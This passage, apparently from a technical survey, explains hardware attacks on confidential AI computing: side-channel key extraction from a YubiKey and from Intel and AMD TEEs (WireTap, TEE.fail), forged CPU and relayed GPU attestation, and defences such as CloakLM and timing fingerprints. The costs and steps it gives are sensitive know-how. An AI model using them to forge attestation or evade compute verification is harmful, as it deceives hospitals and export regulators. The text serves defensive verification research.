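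The main target was a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device people plug into a computer or phone to log in to websites. Roche recorded 200 signatures in about five minutes and chose six that suited the method. Five of them revealed the key. The analysis took about 24 hours, most of it manual work, and Roche estimates that an automated version would take less than an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. A more expensive oscilloscope used for the YubiKey added about €30,000, although Roche thinks the one in the basic setup would have been enough.

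The attacker has to open the device's case, and has to close it again to avoid suspicion. If the website also asks for a password, the attacker needs that too.

Roche describes the result as a clone of the device for one account. A YubiKey creates a separate key for each account, so an attacker who wants access to another account has to make new recordings. The attacker gets a 256-bit number that ordinary software can use, but that number doesn't turn other hardware into a YubiKey.

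Websites can use a login counter, much like the one in Ganesan's design for AI agents, to look for clones. If the counter is too low at the owner's next login, the website can lock the account, but by then the thief may already have got in.

According to NinjaLab, the company where Roche works, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security evaluations at the highest levels. A certificate is therefore fairly weak evidence that a chip doesn't leak its key. NinjaLab lists all existing Infineon TPMs as affected, but Roche carried out the complete attack only on the YubiKey and a smart card. On a TPM, he found a calculation that looked the same but did not extract a key.

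Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced the faulty software in firmware version 5.7 in May 2024, but owners can't update older devices. Infineon responded by making the mask as long as the nonce. NinjaLab still considers it safer to log in with an affected YubiKey than without one, because stealing a password online is much easier than this attack.

### WireTap and TEE.fail: watching encrypted memory

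Server processors are also vulnerable to someone who can watch data move between the processor and main memory. Intel's server TEEs share the weakness that HyperTheft exploited in AMD's. Their encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Software can't read that text on Intel's processors, but someone with physical access to the memory connection can.

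Repeated encrypted text can reveal a nonce. To calculate r quickly, the signing software often prepares a table of values and uses one entry for each small group of bits in k. With groups of two bits, a nonce of 9 (001001 in binary) would use entries 0, 2 and 1. Even when programmers hide this choice from timing and cache attacks, an attacker who knows which encrypted text belongs to which entry can see which entries the software used and work out the nonce.

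In 2025 a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used this weakness to extract an attestation key from Intel's SGX, in an attack they called WireTap. The attack requires physical access to the server and second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took 45 minutes. The team told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with such a key could pass as genuine SGX hardware while running the code without SGX's protection.

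WireTap worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to current servers with DDR5 memory and to newer TEEs that protect whole virtual machines. The setup again cost less than $1,000, whereas an earlier study had estimated the cost at about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which a dishonest operator already does.

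Researchers extracted the PCK from Intel machines that had every security update and that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. A single signing operation was enough to leak an attestation key. With the PCK, they approved their own attestation keys and signed reports for programs that ran with no protection.

On AMD's servers, they recovered signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the operator's software, but it can't hide the signals passing between the chips.

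### How the GPU check passed

Chuang and colleagues also ran AI work on a GPU outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation check. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it had come from their own, without extracting a key.

Normally, protected software on the CPU makes sure that the GPU that signed the report is also the GPU doing the work. The customer trusts that software because of the CPU's own attestation, which the researchers could now forge. They demonstrated the attack on two applications, including a chat interface for a language model.

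The hospital's provider could do much the same. It could use a copied CPU key to sign a report that the medical model was running in a TEE, and get a genuine report from an enrolled GPU elsewhere. The provider would have cloned the CPU's identity but only relayed the GPU's. If someone disconnected both original machines, the provider could still forge new CPU reports but could not obtain a new GPU report.

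The method can also extract keys that aren't used for attestation. On Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs inside SGX, all the computers that process transactions share one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one computer's enclave that is used for exchanging secrets rather than for signing. They used it to obtain the master key, which exposed private data across the whole network.

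### What the thief can and cannot copy

A stolen attestation key is a copy of a credential. The thief's computer doesn't acquire the original chip's delays, speed or memory-cell start-up pattern, but a verifier that checks only signatures can't detect the difference, and any number of machines can use the same key at once.

The damage also depends on what the verifier accepts. Each Intel processor has its own PCK, so stealing one exposes only that processor's identity. But if a service accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can use one stolen key to pass off any number of unprotected machines as genuine. The hospital accepts only the enrolled processor's key, so a key stolen from another server would fail. This helps against outsiders, but less against the provider, which has the enrolled server in its own building and could try to steal its key.

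Ordinary AI inference doesn't use the attestation key. Cache traces can reveal a model's words, and loop counts can reveal its layers, but neither contains any information about the key, no matter how long a neighbour records the medical model.

An operator who can interrupt an enclave while it runs a neural network can also interrupt it while it signs. Dutly and colleagues recovered a signing key from an SGX enclave this way, using only software. The attacker must take measurements during the signing, on a part of the hardware that the signing software uses.

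### Whose job is physical security?

Intel and AMD don't regard these memory attacks as failures of their products. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope for SGX and its other TEEs, which were never meant to resist them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that NVIDIA also treats physical attacks as out of scope.

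This position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers or a curious administrator. It is much less reassuring when the customer suspects the person with physical access. The hospital, for example, wants to catch a provider that cheats, and an export authority wants to catch a chip's owner. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with their own server, wherever it is, as long as it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues point out that these networks use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, although the manufacturers assume that the operator keeps the server physically secure.

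### Revoking and replacing keys

A manufacturer can *revoke* a stolen key by adding it to a list that verifiers check. NVIDIA offers an online service for checking the status of its certificates. A revoked key can also be replaced with a new one, unlike a timing fingerprint, which is fixed in the chip.

Revocation works only if someone finds out about the theft. A forged quote has a valid signature, and Keysight (2025) notes that a verifier can't tell it from a genuine one. A discreet thief may be able to use the key for years. Revoking the key also cuts off the genuine chip, which then needs a new key and a new enrolment.

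Replacing a leaked key helps if the cause of the leak is gone. For example, after a manufacturer fixes its TPM's signing software, the owner can create a new key that doesn't leak. Replacing the key doesn't help against an owner who can repeat the TEE.fail attack, because that owner can extract the new key in the same way.

That problem is likely to last on existing processors. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that no update to the processor's internal code can change how it encrypts memory, and they expect attacks on the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers encrypted memory more strongly but could protect at most 512 megabytes. The server version can protect up to a terabyte, and the researchers say that making the stronger encryption work at that size needs more research.

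### Keeping the chip in a guarded building

Since the attacks need physical access, some services now try to verify where a server is. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches that blockchain projects are adopting. One checks that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre. The stricter one accepts only specific processors that someone has confirmed are in a safe place.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres as a real barrier. It also says TEE.fail takes 15 minutes, so the guards would have to prevent even a brief visit by an unauthorized person. A key extracted before the server arrived at the data centre would still work there, so the processor needs either protection from the start or a new key on arrival.

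The hospital could ask that the enrolled server be kept in a data centre run by a separate company that doesn't let the provider touch the hardware. The hospital would then rely on that company's guards as well as on Intel's signatures. Export control is harder because the owner may control the building too. A machine in the approved country with a copy of the key could then answer the location check while the real chip is abroad. This is why Tee and Happel proposed a fingerprint instead.

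## Can the leakage be closed while the fingerprint stays usable?

The leakage can mostly be closed while the fingerprint stays usable. A timing fingerprint needs differences between chips that a program can measure. Side-channel defences try to remove or hide measurable differences, but most do this by hiding what a program is doing or keeping other customers away from it, and they do not change the chip's own delays. For the same reason, they do little to stop someone from copying the fingerprint.

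### Constant-time code

*Constant-time* code, which does the same work whatever its secret data are, requires much more computation for a mixture-of-experts model. Kalyanapu and colleagues describe a model that normally runs 2 of its 16 experts for each input. To hide which experts it chose, it would have to run all 16 and discard 14 of the results, which could take eight times as long.

Constant-time code is also hard to get right. In *CACHEQL*, Yuan, Liu and Wang (2022) examined the then-latest versions of OpenSSL, MbedTLS and Libgcrypt, three cryptographic libraries that used constant-time methods for sensitive parts. They still found hundreds of previously unknown places where the program's behaviour depended on the secret key. Many were in preparatory steps, such as decoding the key, which earlier tools had not analysed because the traces were too long for them to handle.

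None of this removes a device fingerprint. Alpay and Başaran's probe already reads the same lines of memory the same number of times on every run, and the two L40s still gave different results. Constant-time code only hides differences between inputs run on the same chip, so two chips can still be told apart. It might even make the chip's own delays easier to see in a trace, because less of the variation would come from the input.

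### Separate hardware for each customer

An operator can divide a cache so each customer uses only their own part, which stops Prime+Probe because the attacker can no longer push the victim's data out. Giving each customer a whole GPU isolates customers further, but Song and colleagues still found a timing channel through the host's main memory.

The drawback is unused capacity, which matters for small models, but *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that large language models usually occupy whole servers anyway.

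The same idea works for caches managed by software. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *What Browsers Do in the Shaders*, studied WebGPU, which lets web pages run programs on a visitor's GPU. The browser or driver may keep a compiled copy of a program, so a page can time the compilation to learn whether the visitor's computer has compiled it before. A real browser would separate the caches internally. Santos-Grueiro only approximated this, by changing the program's text so that the system could not reuse the old copy. In a small test on Windows, this lowered the attacker's detection score from 0.994 to 0.606, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and added about 6 milliseconds to each repeat compilation. A larger test on an Apple M1 lowered the score by 0.239 and added about half a millisecond.

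Exclusive use of a GPU helps an honest verifier because no other customer's workload disturbs the probe, but it doesn't keep the fingerprint secret from the operator or the next customer. If the hospital rents only part of a GPU, it has to enrol and check the same part each time.

### Coarser clocks and added noise

A coarse clock hides brief events much better than lasting ones. In Santos-Grueiro's tests on the M1, an attacker with a precise clock could detect programs that another browser had already compiled, with a score of 0.718, where 1 is perfect. When the attacker could observe only the browser's successive screen updates, the score fell to 0.512, close to guessing. But the attacker could still tell from those updates whether another program was using the GPU, with a score of 0.946 on a different scale where 1 is also perfect. This is presumably because a busy GPU delays many updates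 in a row.

Anyone can make the small timing differences in a device fingerprint detectable on a coarse clock by repeating the measurement. The typical gap between same-numbered SMs on the two L40s was 12.4 cycles, or about 5 nanoseconds. Over the probe's 8,192 reads, this adds up to about 41 microseconds, enough to show on a clock with 5-microsecond steps. A clock with one-millisecond steps would hide the gap until someone made about 25 times as many reads. Measuring the L40's whole map would then take about 14 minutes instead of 33 seconds, and the verifier would need that time at every check, while a forger would need it only once.

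Attackers can also magnify small timing differences. Kalyanapu and colleagues used the wake-up delay of Intel's AMX matrix unit to increase a 200-cycle difference to 10,000 cycles, which let them distinguish a cache hit from a miss with a very coarse clock.

Random noise has a similar weakness, because averaging reduces it. To hide a 12.4-cycle gap from an observer who averages 8,192 reads, the delay added to each read would need a standard deviation of about 1,100 cycles (12.4 × √8,192), four times the length of a normal read. The observer could still overcome it by taking more reads.

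Making every read as slow as the slowest one would add less delay. On the first L40, it would raise the average read time by 22 per cent, from about 278 cycles to 339. If every card took the same fixed time for every read, an attacker would learn nothing by averaging measurements, but the verifier would lose the fingerprint too.

Leaving the differences visible can also improve performance. Alpay and Başaran used the map to give more work to the faster SMs, and a job limited by cache delays finished up to 11 per cent sooner. A job limited by the speed of main memory gained only 0.9 per cent.

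### Keeping the AMX unit in one state

Keeping the AMX unit in the same power state all the time removes the signal that GATEBLEED relies on, at a cost in either electricity or speed. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured these costs:

| State of the AMX unit | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Always warm | up to 12% | none |
| First power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Second power-saving stage | 5% | 11.1% |
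| Fully cold before every use | none | 35% |

They consider it more practical to reset the unit whenever the processor switches between programs. At fewer than ten switches per second, this raises power use and reduces speed by less than 2 per cent. At 1,000 per second, it raises power use by 11.6 per cent and reduces speed by 30 per cent. Resetting might not help when two programs share a core through simultaneous multithreading, because they can run at the same time without a switch.

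A GPU fingerprint doesn't use the AMX unit, so this defence leaves it unchanged. Closing the leakage while keeping CPU-Auth usable is harder, because CPU-Auth recognises a processor by how its speed changes between work and rest. Holding the whole processor at one speed would close some side channels but also remove much of what CPU-Auth measures.

### Shuffling a model in memory

CloakLM protects a model from someone who copies the GPU's memory or records the data travelling to it, but doesn't know how the software arranged the weights. Serving software usually stores weights in large continuous blocks, in the order of the model's layers, which makes a raw copy easy to interpret. CloakLM changes this in three ways:

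- It loads the layers in a random order.
- It scatters each layer's 2-megabyte pages around the GPU's physical memory, and can move them again while the model is running.
- It fills spare capacity on the PCIe link with dummy traffic, which slows down copying.

The GPU finds the weights through its address tables, so the model's answers don't change.

In one test, Jain and colleagues tried to rebuild models from copies of GPU memory by putting the pieces in different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time when it was used. The failure is unsurprising for an attacker who tries orders one by one, because 64 megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

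A better attacker would look for clues to where each page belongs. For example, if the hospital's medical model were a further-trained version of a published one, the attacker could compare each page with the published weights and probably work out where most of the pages belong. That would be a harder test of CloakLM than the one Jain and colleagues ran.

CloakLM was also tested against an attack that records PCIe traffic, but the recording was emulated in software. The accuracy of a stolen yes-or-no classifier fell from about 90 per cent to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

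CloakLM adds little delay once the model is running. It lengthens loading by about 9 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. The researchers describe this as 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, which fits those times only if each parameter is one byte. Scattering the pages takes about another 1.5 seconds per GPU. The researchers measured no slowdown in normal use when the pages were scattered at most once every 1,500 steps.

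The dummy traffic only delays a thief, since copying 48 gigabytes takes just over eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. Jain and colleagues claim only to make theft harder, not impossible. They assume the machine running the model can be trusted, and they exclude attacks that use timing, caches, power or a compromised host. CloakLM therefore offers no protection against an operator who controls the operating system and can read the address tables.

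It should also leave most of a device fingerprint intact, because it moves data without changing the paths between SMs and memory. An SM's average delay should stay the same. The fingerprint's finer details could change if the probe's data moved to different physical pages between checks. Jain and colleagues didn't test the effect on fingerprints.

### Measuring a leak in bits

To compare defences, engineers need to measure how much still leaks. CacheQL, the tool that Yuan, Liu and Wang built to examine the cryptographic libraries, uses *mutual information*, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about a secret after someone sees a trace:

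leak = uncertainty before seeing the trace − average uncertainty afterwards

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a program's secret is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, so an attacker starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The program reads from table A if the secret is 0 and from table B otherwise. An attacker who sees a read from A learns the secret, a leak of 2 bits. An attacker who sees a read from B can rule out only 0, a leak of log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The program reads from A a quarter of the time, so the average leak is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits.

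Min-entropy gives a different answer for the same program. Before seeing anything, the attacker guesses the secret correctly a quarter of the time. After seeing A they are always right, and after seeing B they are right a third of the time, so they succeed half the time overall. Doubling the chance of a correct guess is a leak of 1 bit. Min-entropy is usually the better measure for an identity, because an impostor needs only one correct guess.

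Adding up leaks from different parts of a program can count the same information several times. An older tool, Abacus, reported a leak of 413.6 bits from an encryption program with a 128-bit key. CacheQL put the leak at 128.0 bits. It trains a neural network to distinguish a key paired with its own trace from a key paired with another key's trace. The better the network does this on new examples, the more the traces reveal. The result is an estimate, since a pattern that the network misses could still help an attacker.

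A leakage total for one program may not apply to another. Mohammadi and colleagues note that a model's weights can leak much more in some layers than in others, depending on the model's structure and input.

More recent studies also report results in bits, but they measure different things. Alpay and Başaran say that one delay reveals roughly 6 to 7 bits of information about which of the L40's 142 SMs a program is running on. That figure does not measure how hard the card is to imitate. Santos-Grueiro found that WebGPU fingerprints carried 10.097 bits in a study of 1,095 browser records. Every record was different, so this is the highest figure that a sample of that size could give (log₂ 1,095 ≈ 10.097).

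### Why 20 bits can be harmless or enough

The same leak can break one identity and be harmless to another. The table shows what would remain after a side channel revealed 20 useful bits. The last row assumes, for illustration, that each SM's delay carries 5 bits of its own.

| Identity | Unknown bits before the leak | Unknown bits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A random 128-bit key | 128 | 108 |
| An SRAM pattern with 300 bits left after its helper data | 300 | at least 280 |
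| An L40's map, if its two unused SMs explain every difference between cards | 13.3 | 0 |
| An L40's map, if all 142 SMs vary independently | 710 | 690 |

The last two rows describe the same card. Nobody can say whether a 20-bit leak matters until someone measures enough L40s to learn why their maps differ.

### Checks that assume the attacker knows the fingerprint

Since anyone who rents a card can measure its map, a verifier should assume that attackers have a copy. Tee and Happel use seeded challenges, which defeat saved answers, but haven't tested the challenges against an emulator.

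A strict tolerance keeps out rough imitations but not exact copies, and it may reject the genuine device. Of the 80 browsers tested more than once in Santos-Grueiro's study, only 57 gave exactly the same fingerprint every time, so a verifier that required an exact match would have rejected the other 23. A simpler fingerprint, which used only the features that WebGPU reports about the GPU, stayed the same for all 80 but divided the study's 1,095 records into only 122 groups. These browsers ran on many kinds of device, so the figures don't apply directly to identical GPUs, but a GPU verifier faces the same trade-off. None of the GPU studies has tested a tolerance against deliberate forgeries.

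The verifier could also require both a key and a fingerprint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model inside a TEE when its user doesn't trust the operator. It recommends letting every party inspect the protected program, so the hospital could ask for the program to include the probe. The program would run both the model and the probe on the GPU, then add the medical answer and the probe's results to the usual signed report. The hospital would compare the probe's results with the enrolled fingerprint.

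A provider could run a separate probe on the enrolled card while running the model elsewhere. This design would address that weakness because the signature would show that the same program did both jobs. It would still depend on the TEE, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list side channels in both CPUs and AI accelerators among the TEE's risks.

The TEE might also interfere with the probe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say an accelerator in protected mode should switch off its measurement features, such as performance counters, because attackers could use them to bypass the protection. Alpay and Başaran's probe needs only ordinary memory reads and a clock, so it might still work, but they didn't try it in that mode.

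How much protection the fingerprint adds depends on the attacker. An attacker needs both the key and the map, so someone who stole only the key would fail, as would a former customer who has only the map. An owner with physical access could extract the key and measure the map in a couple of minutes, so a fixed map would add almost no protection against them. A fingerprint that changes with a seed would be more useful, because the owner would have to keep the real card connected or build an emulator.

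Suppose 1 attacker in 100 can extract the key and 1 in 10 can forge the fingerprint. If the two abilities are unrelated, only 1 in 1,000 can do both. But if everyone who can extract the key can also forge the fingerprint, 1 in 100 can still do both. The genuine card also has to pass both checks, so a noisy fingerprint would cause false alarms that a key alone would not.

The GPU studies tested their fingerprints without a key. SAGE, with its timed challenge and protected CPU program, comes closest to a design that combines the two, but it doesn't identify the individual card. To test the combination, researchers could give an attacker the extracted key and a day with the enrolled card, then disconnect the card and send the attacker a new seed.
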